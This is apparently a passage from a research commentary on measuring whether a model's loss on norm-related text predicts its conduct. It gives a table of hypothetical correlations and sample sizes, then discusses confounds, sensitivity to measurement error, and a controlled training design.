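| Norm loss and conduct | Ordinary loss and conduct | Norm loss and ordinary loss | Partial correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.95 | −0.12 | 540 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 125 |
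| −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.95 | −0.52 | 30 |

An effect as small as the one in the first row would be almost impossible to detect. Shapira and colleagues managed to compare 120 base models with their post-trained versions, but models from the same developer share data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The second row is a reason to include verdict-only loss, which is probably less closely related to ordinary loss than whole-text loss is.

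The third row is more encouraging, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Moving one correlation from −0.6 to −0.7 turns a negligible effect into a large one, and measurement error could do the same. If the ordinary text is a poor match or there is too little of it, loss on it won't fully account for general ability, and the analysis will wrongly attribute the remainder to loss on norm text. The researchers should repeat the analysis with a general ability score as a second control, and check whether a formula fitted to some developers' models predicts the conduct of other developers' models.

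Researchers could avoid much of this by training several copies of one model with extra norm text and several with the same amount of extra ordinary text, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing their conduct. The two losses would then no longer rise and fall together, and they would know what caused any difference in conduct. But most research groups can afford to do this only with small models, which are such poor agents that the tasks would have to be very simple.
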